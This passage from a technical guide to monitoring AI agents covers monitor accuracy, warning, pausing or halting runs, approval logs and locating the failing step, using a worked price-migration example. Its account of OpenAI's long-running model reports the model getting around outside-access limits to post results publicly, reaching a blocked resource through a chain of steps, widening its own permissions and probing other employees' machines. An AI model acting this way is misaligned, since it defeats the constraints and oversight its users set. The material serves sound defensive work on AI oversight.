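| Dangerous actions missed (1,000 synthetic data leaks) | 1.8% | 5.7% |

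The second pass removes most of the unnecessary blocks but also lets dangerous actions through more often. The 17% comes from only 52 real cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the model had recognised the danger but treated something the user had said earlier as permission. For example, a request to "clean up the PR" does not authorise overwriting a repository's history.

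This monitor checks whether the user authorised an action, not whether the action is correct. It would probably allow all 18 batches, because the company did ask for new prices and notices, and the monitor would never read the raw account data.

Giving the monitor more to read doesn't guarantee reliable detection either. When Dubey had Gemini 2.5 Flash judge agents' steps, it caught 55% of the failures and raised false alarms on 5% of the healthy cases. It caught every case where the agent had drifted from its goal, but only 18% of those where corrupted content had entered the agent's context. The statistical monitor caught all of the corrupted-content cases, which is an argument for running both. A judge may also need its own tools to inspect the environment, as *Online Monitoring and Corrective Steering of Programming Agents* (2026) points out, and that raises the cost substantially.

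### OpenAI's long-running model

The best-known case for reading whole trajectories comes from OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026). OpenAI had given a limited internal group access to a model built to work on its own for very long periods. Earlier models usually stopped and returned to the user when they met a restriction, but this one often kept trying. In one internal evaluation, the model was told to post results only to Slack, but the benchmark's instructions asked for a submission to a public GitHub repository. After about an hour, the model found a way past the limits on outside access and posted the results publicly.

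Many existing controls judged one action at a time, blocking forbidden actions and asking the user about sensitive ones. In another incident, a control stopped the model from reaching something it was not supposed to have, and the model reached it anyway through a series of steps that could each look acceptable. Its purpose was clear from the whole sequence, and the model had also stated it openly in its comments to the user and in its reasoning. A monitor like Anthropic's, which leaves out the agent's own text, would have had to infer that purpose from the tool calls alone. An agent's text can therefore be the best evidence of what it is doing, even though it might mislead a monitor in other cases.

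OpenAI paused internal access to the model. It built new evaluations from the incidents, trained the model to follow its instructions over long runs, and gave users a better view of what the model was doing in their sessions. It also added a monitor that reads the whole trajectory as it develops and looks for signs that the model is bypassing a user's constraint or a security boundary. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who can let the work continue if the alarm was false.

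To test the monitor, OpenAI went back to a small set of internal deployment environments in which the model had misbehaved and ran them again with the new safeguards. By its account, the safeguards caught "considerably more misaligned actions", and everything they missed was of low severity. Three of the misses were these:

- The model started a second coding session with looser permissions than the job required.
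- It explored other machines without a good reason, and tried unsuccessfully to reach some that belonged to other employees.
- It issued a command that would have killed every process it had permission to kill, but the command timed out.

The last one seems to have received a low rating partly because the command happened to fail. The monitor would have missed the same command if it had worked.

OpenAI gives no detection rate, false alarm rate or number of environments, so outsiders can't tell how much "considerably more" is. The test was also a rerun with a live model, although OpenAI calls it a replay. OpenAI concedes in a footnote that the model might not take the same misaligned action each time, because of randomness and imperfect reconstruction of the environments. If a rerun produced no alert, the monitor may have missed something or the model may have behaved well that time. OpenAI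 doesn't specify whether the reruns used the retrained model. If they did, the monitor's contribution would be even harder to isolate. OpenAI restored limited access after the test and reports no serious circumvention in the several weeks that followed.

### Where each monitor would fire in the price migration

| Monitor | When it would fire | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Rule that asks about price cuts above 20% | Only on plans under $50, if the field contains "10" | $10 off an $80 plan is only 12.5% |
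| Rule that recomputes prices from the raw discount field | Step 13, before the first write | Its author knew that discounts are percentages |
| Rule that asks before any email to customers | Step 31, before the first notice | By then all 18 batches of wrong prices are in the database |
| Check on execution errors | Never | No call fails |
| Check that every account has a price and a notice | Never | The counts would be right at the end |
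| Language model that reads only user messages and tool calls | Probably never | The user asked for new prices and notices |
| Language model that reads the whole trajectory | Step 12 at the earliest | It can compare the agent's pricing rule with the plan's terms |

The alert at step 32 fits the last row best, though it could have come twenty steps earlier. The monitor may have missed the one wrong sentence at step 12 and raised an alert only when the first notices to customers described the discount as $10 instead of the 10% in the plan's terms. If the terms don't give the unit either, even this monitor has nothing to compare "10" with and would have to look up the unit elsewhere.

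### Testing a monitor on stored traces

A company that has kept its traces can test a monitor on them before it goes live, without running the agent again:

1. Divide the traces by task, so that no task used to build the monitor turns up in the final test.
2. Feed the monitor each trace one step at a time, and hide the later steps and the outcome.
3. Use a separate set of successful runs to choose the alarm threshold, for example one that flags 10% of them.
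4. On traces the monitor has never read, count the failed runs it flags and the successful runs it flags, and note how much of each run remained at the first alert.

*PrefixGuard* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) followed much the same procedure with a small neural network, but describes dividing the traces rather than the tasks. With the threshold set for 10% false alarms, the network flagged between 56% and 93% of failed runs, depending on the benchmark. Two simpler methods flagged at least 81% on three of the four benchmarks, but only just before the runs ended. In the price migration, an alert at step 40 would come after the last notice. A large language model that judged the same kind of traces without training on them did far worse than the small network and had to be called at every step.

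Testing a monitor on finished traces can therefore overstate how well it detects failures during a run. In an experiment with web research tasks, *Last Step Matters* (2026) measured a language model monitor by its AUROC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen failed run gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen successful one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect monitor 1. The monitor scored 0.68 halfway through the runs and 0.81 at the end. The AUROC of the agent's own stated confidence rose from 0.56 to 0.93, so it beat the monitor at the end but was little better than guessing halfway through, when someone could still have stepped in.

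A high score may also reflect how hard the tasks were. Suppose half of a company's tasks are hard and fail 90% of the time, while the other half are easy and fail 10% of the time. A monitor that gives every hard task the same high score, and every easy task the same low one, has an AUROC of

0.9 × 0.9 + ½ × (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9) = 0.90

without reading a single step of any run. The first term covers pairs in which the failed run was hard and the successful one easy, and the second counts ties as half. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) therefore compares failed and successful runs of the same task by the same model, where this monitor would score 0.5. *Hard Issue, Weak Model, or Bad Run?* (2026) recommends reporting such a score next to the pooled one. It is a cheap precaution, provided that the company has stored several runs of each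 task.

What counts as a failed run depends on where the label comes from. If it comes from the harness, the archive would record the price migration as a success. Huang and colleagues checked 265 customer service runs that the benchmark had scored as successful and found that 21 had broken explicit rules. Labels based on people's reports can miss failures too. According to SecurityBrief New Zealand, an earlier OpenAI monitor for internal coding agents flagged every interaction that employees had separately reported, but that is little evidence of how well it detects failures that employees didn't notice.

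Testers can make up for the shortage of labelled failures by planting some. For the price migration, they could take a trace of a correct run and change the prices in one batch, so that they know exactly where the error begins. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that Apollo Research, an AI safety company, tested Anthropic's monitor by inserting synthetic attacks into real coding trajectories. After Anthropic strengthened the monitor, its miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. Some of the attacks came from a set Anthropic had never seen, which makes it less likely that the monitor had merely learned the examples.

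But planted failures may be easier to find than natural ones. Dubey's statistical monitors worked reasonably well on many planted errors, yet on natural failures they ranked runs no better than chance until recalibrated. They caught one of three fabricated results, which is not encouraging, though three cases are too few to estimate a rate.

### How the agent responds to an interruption

A stored trace can't show what an agent would have done if it had been interrupted. Suppose a monitor reads the stored trace of the price migration and raises an alert at step 14. In the trace, nobody interrupted the agent, and it kept writing wrong prices. If interrupted, it might have reread the discount field, ignored the message or started changing data that had been correct. Similarly, the trace of a successful run can't show whether interrupting the agent for a false alarm would have made the run fail.

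Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026), in *The Intervention Paradox*, trained a small language model to predict agent failures. It reached an AUROC of 0.94 on stored steps from tasks not used in its training. They then let it intervene in live runs, either by undoing the agent's last action or by adding a warning. On a set of questions that require several steps of research, one agent's success rate fell from 64% to 38.5% under the least harmful setting, while another agent's stayed at 70.3% under its best setting. Both agents had the same monitor, so its AUROC on stored steps could not have predicted this difference.

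Their formula explains why. Let *p* be the share of runs that fail without intervention, *r* the share of those failures that the intervention turns into successes, and *d* the share of successful runs that it ruins. Then

change in success rate = *p* × *r* − (1 − *p*) × *d*

Stored traces are enough to estimate *p* but not *r* or *d*, so Vasudev and colleagues propose a live pilot of 50 tasks, each run with and without the monitor. In a pilot with simulated household tasks, *p* was about 89%, *r* 12% and *d* 56%, which predicts a gain of about 4.5 percentage points in the success rate. The interventions ruined more than half of the runs that would have succeeded, but they still helped overall because there were few such runs. In the full test of 202 tasks, the best setting gained 2.8 points. If an agent succeeded 90% of the time and *r* and *d* stayed the same, the monitor would lower its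 success rate by about 49 points.

Fifty tasks give only rough estimates, particularly of *d* when few runs succeed. A recovery may also just be a lucky second try, so *Hard Issue, Weak Model, or Bad Run?* recommends giving each response to an alarm the same number of attempts when comparing them. For the price migration, the pilot would need a copy of the billing database and a mail tool that sends nothing, because the pilot is partly meant to find out what the agent does wrong when someone interrupts it.

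## Warning the agent, pausing it or stopping it

At step 32 of the price migration, the monitor has raised its alert, the billing database holds 18 batches of wrong prices, and the agent is about to send more notices. The harness can respond in five ways.

| Response | At step 32 | Suits | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record only | The alert goes into the trace and the notices go out | A new monitor whose false alarm rate nobody knows yet | It prevents nothing |
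| Warn | The agent reads that the prices may not match the plan's terms, and may go on | Errors that the agent can check for itself | The agent may ignore the message or misapply it |
| Block | The harness refuses the next batch of notices and the run continues | A single action that is clearly wrong | The agent may reach the same result another way |
| Pause | The run waits until a person decides | An action nobody can undo, when the monitor is unsure | Someone qualified has to be available |
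| Halt | The run ends | A near-certain alert, or an agent that no longer follows instructions | The job stays half done |

The choice depends on how likely the alert is to be right, what the interruption costs, and above all whether anyone can undo the next action. If *p* is the probability that the alert is right, *L* the loss that a pause would prevent and *C* the cost of the pause, then pausing pays when

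*p* × *L* > *C*

Suppose that correcting one wrong notice costs $2 and that a pause takes $40 of someone's time. With 440 notices unsent, *L* is $880, so the pause is worthwhile if *p* is above 4.5%. A monitor that was right only once in 20 alerts would be good enough. At step 13, the next action is a write to 28 accounts, and restoring them might cost $10. Preventing that batch alone would not justify a $40 pause, even with a perfect monitor. The pause is worthwhile only because 17 more batches and the notices would follow, so *L* has to include them.

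*Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) defines the value of an intervention as the expected result with it minus the expected result of carrying on. Two runs that are equally likely to fail can still need different responses, because some mistakes, such as opening the wrong file, may be easier to reverse than others.

Blocking calls can make harmless tasks fail even though the run continues. In *TACT-Bench* (2026), one guard held calls until the agent had completed checklist steps such as getting explicit confirmation. In 1,242 harmless episodes, it held 175 authorised calls that later passed and 147 that never got approval. Those 147 calls occurred in 101 episodes, 100 of which failed. With this guard, 174 harmless episodes failed, compared with 91 with no defence.

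Some software uses the risk estimate to choose the response. In *NEXUS* (2026), when exactly one critical rule fires, a risk score determines whether the software blocks the action or asks the user. Using the score raised the share of test cases in which the software chose the correct one of four responses by 27 percentage points, but only to about two thirds. All the test cases were synthetic.

Even a halt can go wrong. In *Anatomy of an Agent Harness*, Joshi (2026) describes commands that keep running after the harness has discarded the reply that started them, and runs that the harness records as "completed" although an error ended them. Joshi wants every run to have exactly one recorded reason for ending, and no new tool calls or model requests after a stop. In a self-assessment, Joshi's own harness failed the checklist items on both points. Even a successful halt doesn't correct the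 wrong prices already in the billing database.

### How ProbGuard predicts trouble

Wang, Poskitt and colleagues (2026), in *ProbGuard*, describe a monitor that intervenes before an agent breaks a rule, based on how earlier runs developed. Their example is a household agent that must not leave the kitchen for more than ten minutes while the stove is on. The monitor works like this:

1. An expert defines the unsafe state: the stove is on, the agent is out of the kitchen, and ten minutes have passed.
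2. Software reduces each moment of the recorded runs to yes-or-no answers about those three conditions. Each possible combination of answers is a state.
3. The software counts how often the agent moved from one state to another. Of 184 recorded moves from "stove off, agent in the kitchen", 31 led to the stove being on, so that move gets a probability of about 17%. The result is a Markov chain, a model in which the next state depends only on the present one.
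4. For household tasks, the software adds one to the count of every possible move, so that a move nobody has observed doesn't get a probability of zero.
5. During a new run, the monitor looks up the current state and calculates the probability that the run will never reach the unsafe state.
6. If that probability is below a threshold, θ, the monitor intervenes. It can end the run or add an alert to the agent's prompt that gives the rule, the current state and the risky move.

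To see how the calculation works, suppose the stove is on and the agent has just left the kitchen. In earlier runs, its next move was to switch off the stove 60% of the time, to stay away within the limit 30% of the time, and to exceed the limit 10% of the time. These numbers are invented, and switching off the stove counts as the end of the danger. If *u* is the probability of ever reaching the unsafe state, then

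*u* = 0.1 + 0.3*u*, so *u* = 0.1 / 0.7 ≈ 0.14

The probability of staying safe is about 0.86. With θ at 0.9 the monitor intervenes, although the agent hasn't broken the rule yet.

Wang, Poskitt and colleagues tested the monitor on simulated household tasks with an agent built on GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024.

| Response | θ | Unsafe | Completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 40.63% | 59.38% |
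| Halt | 0.3 | 29.17% | 48.96% |
| Halt | 0.5 | 21.35% | 41.14% |
| Halt | 0.7 | 5.20% | 20.31% |
| Halt | 0.9 | 2.60% | 10.42% |
| Reprompt | 0.9 | 14.07% | 47.74% |

Reprompting cut unsafe behaviour by 65.37% and kept 80.4% of baseline task completion, while the strictest halting cut unsafe behaviour by 93.60% but kept only 17.5%. Reprompting lost 0.44 completed tasks for every unsafe run it avoided, and the strictest halting lost 1.29.

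The 93.60% reduction in unsafe runs also depends heavily on how many runs were halted. Without the monitor, the unsafe and completed shares add up to 100%, so each run seems to have counted as one or the other. Under the strictest halting, they add up to only 13%. Letting a random 13% of runs finish and halting the rest would have left about 5.3% of all runs unsafe and 7.7% completed. The monitor did better, with 2.6% unsafe and 10.4% completed, but random halting would have produced most of the drop from 40.63%.

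Wang, Poskitt and colleagues learned each chain from 30 traces, although their analysis requires between 530 and about 100,000 for a formal guarantee in household tasks. With so few traces, adding one to each count can noticeably change the estimated probabilities. If the traces contain ten moves from a state with three possible successors, a move that never occurred gets a probability of 1/13, or about 8%, close to the 10% risk that a θ of 0.9 allows.

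The threshold, θ, needs testing on safe runs too. In a driving simulation, the monitor checked software that wasn't a language model and flagged none of the safe scenarios at a θ of 0.3, 75% at 0.5 and all of them at 0.7.

For the price migration, one of the yes-or-no questions would have to be whether the written prices match the plan's terms. Without that question, a correct migration and a wrong one would pass through the same states, and no number of traces would help distinguish them.

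### Advice to the agent and a gate on its actions

Reprompting leaves the decision to the agent. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compares such advice with a gate that can refuse an action. Both used a language model to predict the consequences of a proposed action. The agent could request a prediction as advice and was free to ignore it, whereas the gate checked each eligible action, blocked those it rated too risky and sent them back for revision.

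The table gives results for office-style digital tasks. Both numbers are scores out of 100, the first for keeping within the rules and the second for completing the task.

| Agent's model | No predictions | Advice | Gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 / 83.6 | 73.4 / 84.4 | 85.1 / 82.4 |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 69.5 / 88.1 | 70.1 / 88.2 | 72.2 / 88.2 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4 / 85.7 | 62.5 / 84.2 | 74.5 / 77.3 |
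| GPT-5.6-Terra | 72.5 / 89.8 | 75.1 / 83.3 | 78.3 / 85.2 |

Advice lowered the safety score for two of the four models. The gate raised it for all four, but completion fell by more than four points for two of them, and the gate used 6.3 times as many tokens as running without predictions. In simulated household tasks, the gate raised the share of tasks that Gemini completed with confirmed safety from 20% to 33%, but lowered GLM's from 28% to 21%.

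The agents asked for advice in only 25% to 47% of the digital runs. After reading it, they usually changed their next action, but the recorded rate of changing an unsafe action to a safe one was at most 20%, and it was zero for GPT-5.6-Terra.

To find out whether the content of the feedback mattered, Zhao and colleagues altered it while keeping the gate. In some conditions they deleted the explanation, garbled its key words, or replaced it with unrelated text or filler of the same length, and kept the original verdict on whether the action was risky. In another they reversed both the verdict and the advice, so the gate blocked actions that the predictor had judged safe and admitted those it had judged risky. They also tried replacing the prediction with the result of executing the action in a sandbox, a separate copy of the environment. For Qwen3.5-27B on the digital tasks, some of the scores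 were:

| Feedback | Safety | Completion |
|---|---|---|
| No prediction and no gate | 76.8 | 83.6 |
| Original prediction | 85.1 | 82.4 |
| Unrelated text, original verdict | 88.6 | 71.9 |
| Reversed verdict and advice | 90.1 | 13.7 |
| Sandbox result | 84.7 | 78.3 |

The gate made Qwen safer even when the explanation was unrelated text, so the safety gain didn't depend on a useful explanation. A useful explanation does seem to have helped the agent finish the task. This pattern doesn't hold for every model, since Gemini did worse on both safety and task completion when the explanation was missing, unrelated or garbled.

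A company that compared gates only by safety score would choose the reversed one. Qwen got its best safety score in the table with the reversed gate because the agent accomplished very little. Gemini scored a perfect 100 for safety with it, but 4.7 for completion.

Correct feedback doesn't always change the outcome. In one household run, the gate blocked an agent from pouring water next to a live power strip and advised switching the strip off. The simulation didn't allow that, so the agent proposed pouring again. The predicted risk was now 0.45, below the gate's limit of 0.7, and the gate let the action through although the strip was still on. In some runs with advice, agents treated a forecast of zero risk as confirmation of what they had already prepared. One filed a compliance report on that basis, and the benchmark recorded a violation of an access rule.

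### A good risk score can still lead to the wrong response

A rule that pauses every run with a risk of failure above 70% ignores whether a pause can still prevent anything. An 80% risk at step 12 of the price migration calls for an interruption, because the agent hasn't written any prices yet. At step 40, after the last notice, a pause would prevent nothing, even though the risk is the same.

In *Calibration Is Not Control*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) measured how much such rules lose. They replayed recorded runs of simulated household tasks up to a chosen point, then tried three actions from the same state: letting the agent continue, handing the task to an expert, and quitting. They scored each action by its outcome minus its costs. This loss, called regret, is the best action's score minus the score of the action the monitor chose.

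Zhang and colleagues trained a monitor to predict failure, and its regret was 0.513. When they trained the same kind of model on the same features to predict how well the handoff would turn out, the regret was 0.094. Among the states with a predicted failure risk above 0.7, a handoff was best in 46% and quitting in 48%, and the two were mixed all along the scale, so no threshold can separate them. Better calibration, which makes events predicted at 80% happen 80% of the time, doesn't help either, because it changes the scores without changing their order. It cut the calibration error of one confidence score from 0.463 to 0.006 but left the regret at 0.318.

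The advantage persisted in 300 live tasks with GPT-5.4 as the expert. The success rate was 45% with a monitor trained on intervention results, which handed off 35% of tasks, and 37% with a monitor trained on failure, which handed off 48%. Handing off every task gave a success rate of 40%.

That result is modest. A failure in those tasks lowered the score by as much as a success raised it, so giving up at once scored zero, and the better monitor scored only 0.03 higher. The gain was also small on two sets of reasoning questions, where the intervention was to have the model check its own answer. The method needs an intervention that can change the outcome and an environment in which developers can run the alternatives from the same point.

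### What the agent does after the message

A warning can do harm even though the agent may ignore it. Vasudev and colleagues found that warnings lowered the success rate of one agent that answered research questions from 64% to around 35%. Undoing the agent's last action had a slightly less harmful effect. By their formula, which weighs repaired failures against ruined successes, interruptions in their household pilot would help only if more than 82% of runs would otherwise fail (0.56 / (0.12 + 0.56) ≈ 0.82).

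The developers have to measure what the agent does next. It may correct itself and finish the task, give up, repeat the action, or try to get the same result another way.

Repetition is the easiest to count, because the harness can compare the new call with the old one. *LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) checked the tool calls of customer service agents against formal rules. When the harness told agents which rule they had broken and gave them a hint, instead of only refusing the call, they repeated fewer blocked calls and recovered 48 actions instead of 34. Task success rose for four of the five models but fell from 75.9% to 71.2% for the largest. Each task ran only once under each condition, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

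A change in how the agent does a task is harder to judge. *The Detour Is the Danger* (2026) gives the example of an agent that should scan a file before uploading it. If the scanner is unavailable, the agent may find another scanner, which is fine, or upload the file without a scan. A test that checks only whether the file arrived would score both equally, so the scorer also has to check that the new method meets the original requirement.

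*AgentAbstain* (2026) counts a stop after a critical tool failure as appropriate if the agent reports the failure and states that it can't complete the task or produce a reliable result. Working around the failure and presenting the result as complete doesn't qualify. By this definition, an agent that stops sending notices and then reports a successful migration hasn't stopped appropriately.

The test should use the exact message that the live monitor will send because, according to *Search Engines Never Say No* (2026), the wording of a refusal affects whether agents abstain. The number of messages matters too. *ControlScope* (Ning, Li and colleagues, 2026) let a reviewing model revise an agent's program as it ran. In two failed file-sorting runs, the agent had already written a replacement that would have worked, but later reviews interrupted it. In another comparison, a later review completed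 an insufficient repair. A monitor that repeats its warning at every step may therefore disrupt the correction it was meant to prompt, but a single warning won't always be enough.

### A test from step 32

Suppose the company wants to know whether a warning would have been enough in the price migration. Its engineers restore the agent's context at step 32 and a copy of the billing database with all 18 wrong batches, and they replace the mail tool with one that records messages instead of sending them. From this checkpoint they rerun the agent 50 times without a warning and 50 times with one. *When to Forget* (2026) uses a similar design for changes to an agent's context, starting every variant from the same checkpoint. It also counts the resources used in the whole continuation, since a change that uses few resources at the start can lead to a lot of searching later.

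The invented results are in the first two rows. The third follows from the definition of a halt.

| Response | Sends the remaining notices | Corrects the prices and finishes | Stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| No warning | 46 (92%) | 4 (8%) | 0 |
| Warning | 11 (22%) | 27 (54%) | 12 (24%) |
| Halt | 0 | 0 | 50 (100%) |

If the company counts only wrong mailings, halting is best, though it never finishes the job. If the company counts every run that sends all the notices as complete, the warning appears to lower completion from 100% to 76%. If it counts only correct completions, the warning raises the rate from 8% to 54%. The company needs the whole row to decide. With 50 runs, the 22% of warned runs that finished incorrectly could plausibly be anywhere from 13% to 35%, and the 54% that finished correctly from 40% to 67%.

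The row also shows when a halt would be better than a warning. Let *W* be the loss from a wrong mailing and *S* the loss from a stopped run, and assume a correct finish causes no loss. The average loss is 0.22*W* + 0.24*S* with a warning and *S* with a halt, so the halt is better if *W* is more than about 3.5 times *S*. *W* might well be that large for notices about prices.

The engineers should also read the individual runs. The 11 that sent the notices may include some that repeated the blocked-out plan word for word and others that first tried to correct the prices but set another wrong value. The 12 that stopped sent no more notices but left the wrong prices in place, and someone should check whether the agent reported that. A run among the 27 is fully repaired only if the first 60 customers got a correction.

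The company also needs a test with correct prices in the database, because a test on faulty runs can't measure the harm from false alarms. Suppose that 20 of every 1,000 migrations contain this error, and that the monitor catches 80% of them and flags 5% of the other 980. It would warn the agent in 16 faulty runs and prevent about 11 wrong mailings (16 × 0.70). It would also warn the agent in 49 healthy runs, and if 24% of those stopped as well, about 12 good migrations would end unnecessarily.

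### Letting a paused run continue

When the harness pauses the run, as OpenAI's trajectory monitor can, it should start no new calls and find out what happened to any still open. A person then decides whether the run continues. If that person sees only a message that the agent wants to send notices and an approve button, the pause achieves little, and people who get many such requests will learn to approve them without reading.

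For the price migration, the person must see the next call in full, including the recipients and the text of the notice. They must also see the reason for the alert, the raw "10" next to the plan's terms, and a list of what has already taken effect (18 batches of prices and 60 notices). The harness should build this view from the trace and the billing database, because the agent's own summary would probably repeat its misreading. Joshi's rule is that approval requests should give the harness's reason first.

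**What the permission covers.** Sankar and colleagues tie a confirmation to the exact proposed call and to the version of the data that the permission depends on. The agent can use it only once. The user confirms on a trusted screen, so a statement in a tool result that the customer has agreed doesn't count. Permission to send one batch of 60 notices would then cover only those recipients and that text. Approving the other batches one by one may be impractical, so the user could grant a wider permission for the same text, the listed customers and a fixed number of notices. The harness has to store this wider permission where the agent can't change it.

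The permission ends when the agent uses it, when the person withdraws it, when it expires, or when the call or the relevant data changes. If a colleague corrects the prices during the pause, the approval of a notice with the old prices is no longer valid, and the harness must request approval again. If nobody answers, the run should stay paused until a deadline and then end, because letting the agent continue after 30 minutes of silence would only delay the call without anyone approving it.

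**What the harness logs.** The log needs the alert, the information on the screen, the person's identity, the decision and the reason for it. Suppose the company has corrected the prices and someone approves a new batch of notices. The entry might look like this:

```
{
  "type": "permission.granted",
  "alert": "evt_171",
  "reviewer": "billing-lead-04",
  "time": "2026-09-14T11:05:12Z",
  "screen_hash": "91ac7e02...",
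  "call_hash": "c41f09d8...",
  "billing_data_version": 8812,
  "uses_allowed": 1,
  "expires": "2026-09-14T11:20:12Z",
  "reason": "Discount is a percentage. Checked new prices and text."
}
```

The harness should write a second entry and mark the permission as used just before it sends the notices. Sankar and colleagues reserve each admitted call in this way so the agent can't repeat a single-use action while its outcome is unknown. If the server crashes before the mail system replies, someone has to check which notices went out before granting a new permission.

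## Finding the step that caused the failure

After pausing the price migration at step 32, a person sees a wrong notice, which was caused by the pricing rule that the agent set at step 12. If the company corrects only the notices or only the prices, the wrong rule stays in the agent's context and may cause errors in the next batch too.

Damage tends to appear late because agents read and plan before they act. *Causal Agent Replay* gives the example of a customer support agent that receives a message with a planted instruction to issue a full refund. The agent looks up the order, decides to refund it, calls the refund tool and writes a confirmation. The money moves when the agent calls the tool, one step after it decides to issue the refund.

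The mistake can also lie between two steps that look more suspicious. *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which one agent retrieved a table of films, a second used it to compare two rankings, and the final answer gave five shared films instead of six. The table was correct, but the second agent had left the tenth-ranked film, *Demon Slayer*, out of a top-ten list, and the final answer repeated the wrong count.

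Researchers usually look for the earliest mistake whose correction would have made the run succeed. The corrected run never took place, so someone reading the trace can make a good guess at which mistake that was but can't confirm it without a new run.

### How well models find the step by reading

Two benchmarks from May 2025 gave the first measurements. Who&When contains 184 failed runs by teams of agents, and annotators marked the responsible agent and step in each. Tests on it compared three methods: giving a model the whole log at once, going through the log step by step, and repeatedly halving the part of the log to be searched. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) reports that the best method named the right step in only 14.2% of cases. It adds that models able to read very long texts also did poorly on TRAIL, a collection of traces in which people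 had marked the errors.

Some of these errors came from how the log was formatted. *DoVer* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) repeated the whole-log test with GPT-4o, and the model often gave a step number higher than the number of steps in the log. Numbering the steps raised its accuracy from 6% to 21% on hand-built agent teams, and from 15% to 40% on automatically generated ones.

The labels are also less certain than a single accuracy figure suggests. Ma and colleagues re-examined 29 cases and doubted the label in 14, including seven where they found no clear error at the marked step. GPT-5 matched the label in 53% of the clear cases but only 7% of the doubtful ones. Annotators disagree outside this benchmark too. When three annotators independently marked failures for Luan and colleagues, they all chose the same step in 74% of cases.

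The best result on Who&When as of October 2026 seems to be DeFA's 52.7% accuracy. DeFA first works out which earlier steps' results each step used. It then marks suspicious steps, traces where their content came from and what it affected, and has a model choose among them. When Deng and colleagues gave the model the same candidates without the links between steps, accuracy fell to 40.2%. The table compares DeFA with the three original methods, all using a recent model, GLM-5.2.

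| Method | Exact step | Within three steps |
|---|---|---|
| Whole log at once | 17.9% | 68.5% |
| Step by step | 27.2% | 60.9% |
| Halving the log | 31.5% | 60.9% |
| DeFA | 52.7% | 71.7% |

An engineer who only wants to know roughly where to look gains little from DeFA, which makes almost nine model calls per run, compared with one for the whole-log method. In a ten-step run, though, a margin of three steps either way can cover seven of the ten. Long runs are much harder. DeFA found the exact step in only 17.2% of runs with 33 to 130 steps, a group that would include the price migration.

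Naming the agent that caused a failure is easier than finding the step, and DeFA named the right agent in 72.3% of cases. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) notes that a prediction can name the right agent but pick the wrong turn. Another method, which filters out irrelevant steps before a model reads the rest, reached 50.0% step accuracy in the tests in *Cascade Failure Attribution for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026).

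Reported scores are much higher for planted errors. On Who&When Pro, a later benchmark built with such errors, DeFA scored 80.3%, but the whole-log method already scored 69.7%.

A model may also score well because of where the labels tend to fall. If the marked step is usually the last one, always guessing the last step will usually be right. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) therefore recommends subtracting the score of the best guess that ignores the content, such as always naming the first, middle or last step. On every benchmark that *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) examined, a predictor that never checked one step against another matched or beat GPT-4.1. That doesn't show that DeFA relies on such patterns, but its 52.7% would be easier to interpret alongside the score of the best guess that ignores the content.

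### Rerunning from a suspected step

Instead of relying on a reader's guess, engineers can test it:

1. Restore the agent's context and its environment to just before the suspected step.
2. Change that step, or have the model decide it again.
3. Let the agent continue to the end, and repeat this several times from the same point.
4. Compare how often the runs fail with and without the change.

The software in *Causal Agent Replay* supports five such changes: redrawing the agent's decision from the same model, forcing a particular action, replacing a tool result, editing the message history, or switching to another model for the rest of the run. Redrawing the decision measures how much of the failure depended on that one draw, because it adds no new information.

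For each step *k*, the software keeps the earlier steps as recorded, redraws step *k* and runs the agent forward *K* times. The recorded run failed, so its failure rate counts as 1, and the estimated effect is

*effect*ₖ = (failed reruns / *K*) − 1

An effect of −0.45 means that 45% of the reruns escaped the failure. The software reports a confidence interval with each estimate.

These effects are easy to misread because the agent also makes all its later decisions again. Here are invented results for the price migration:

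| Reruns start just before | Succeeded |
|---|---|
| Step 5, which reads part of the plan's terms | 10 of 20 |
| Step 12, which misreads the discount | 9 of 20 |
| Step 13, the first wrong write | 0 of 20 |

Step 5 was harmless, but restarting there prevented the failure in half the runs because those runs also repeated step 12. The software therefore reports the latest step whose effect still differs from zero after allowing for chance, which is step 12 in this table. This step is called the point of commitment.

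The rule can point to too late a step if an agent sometimes corrects itself. In the earlier test from step 32, the agent corrected the prices in 4 of 50 reruns without a warning. Four successes are enough to rule out an effect of zero, so the rule would place the cause at step 32 or later, at least twenty steps after the misreading. The more reruns an engineer runs, the more of these rare recoveries will count as effects. A sharp drop between neighbouring starting points, like the one from 9 successes to none, is probably a better clue.

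The published tests used small artificial models with a known cause. In a three-step model whose middle step decided the outcome, the software identified that step. The paper gives no accuracy figure for real failed runs, so nobody can compare the method's accuracy on them with DeFA's. The paper also excludes tools with real side effects.

### Testing a proposed repair

DoVer tests repairs on real agent runs. It divides a failed run into attempts, each with a plan and the steps that carried it out. For each attempt, a language model guesses which step went wrong and writes a new plan or instruction for that point. The software restores the run to that point, applies the edit and lets the agents continue. It does this three times for each edit.

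Ma and colleagues count a guess as supported if at least two of the three reruns succeed. If fewer succeed but the agents carried out the edit in at least two reruns, the guess is partly supported when those reruns also advance by more than about a fifth of the task's milestones, and refuted when they don't. All other guesses are inconclusive. The agents ran on GPT-4o.

| Source of the failed runs | Edits | Supported | Partly supported | Refuted | Inconclusive |
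|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AssistantBench (web research) | 72 | 15% | 4% | 14% | 67% |
| GAIA questions from Who&When | 99 | 16% | 5% | 21% | 58% |
| Easier GAIA questions | 63 | 35% | 13% | 24% | 29% |

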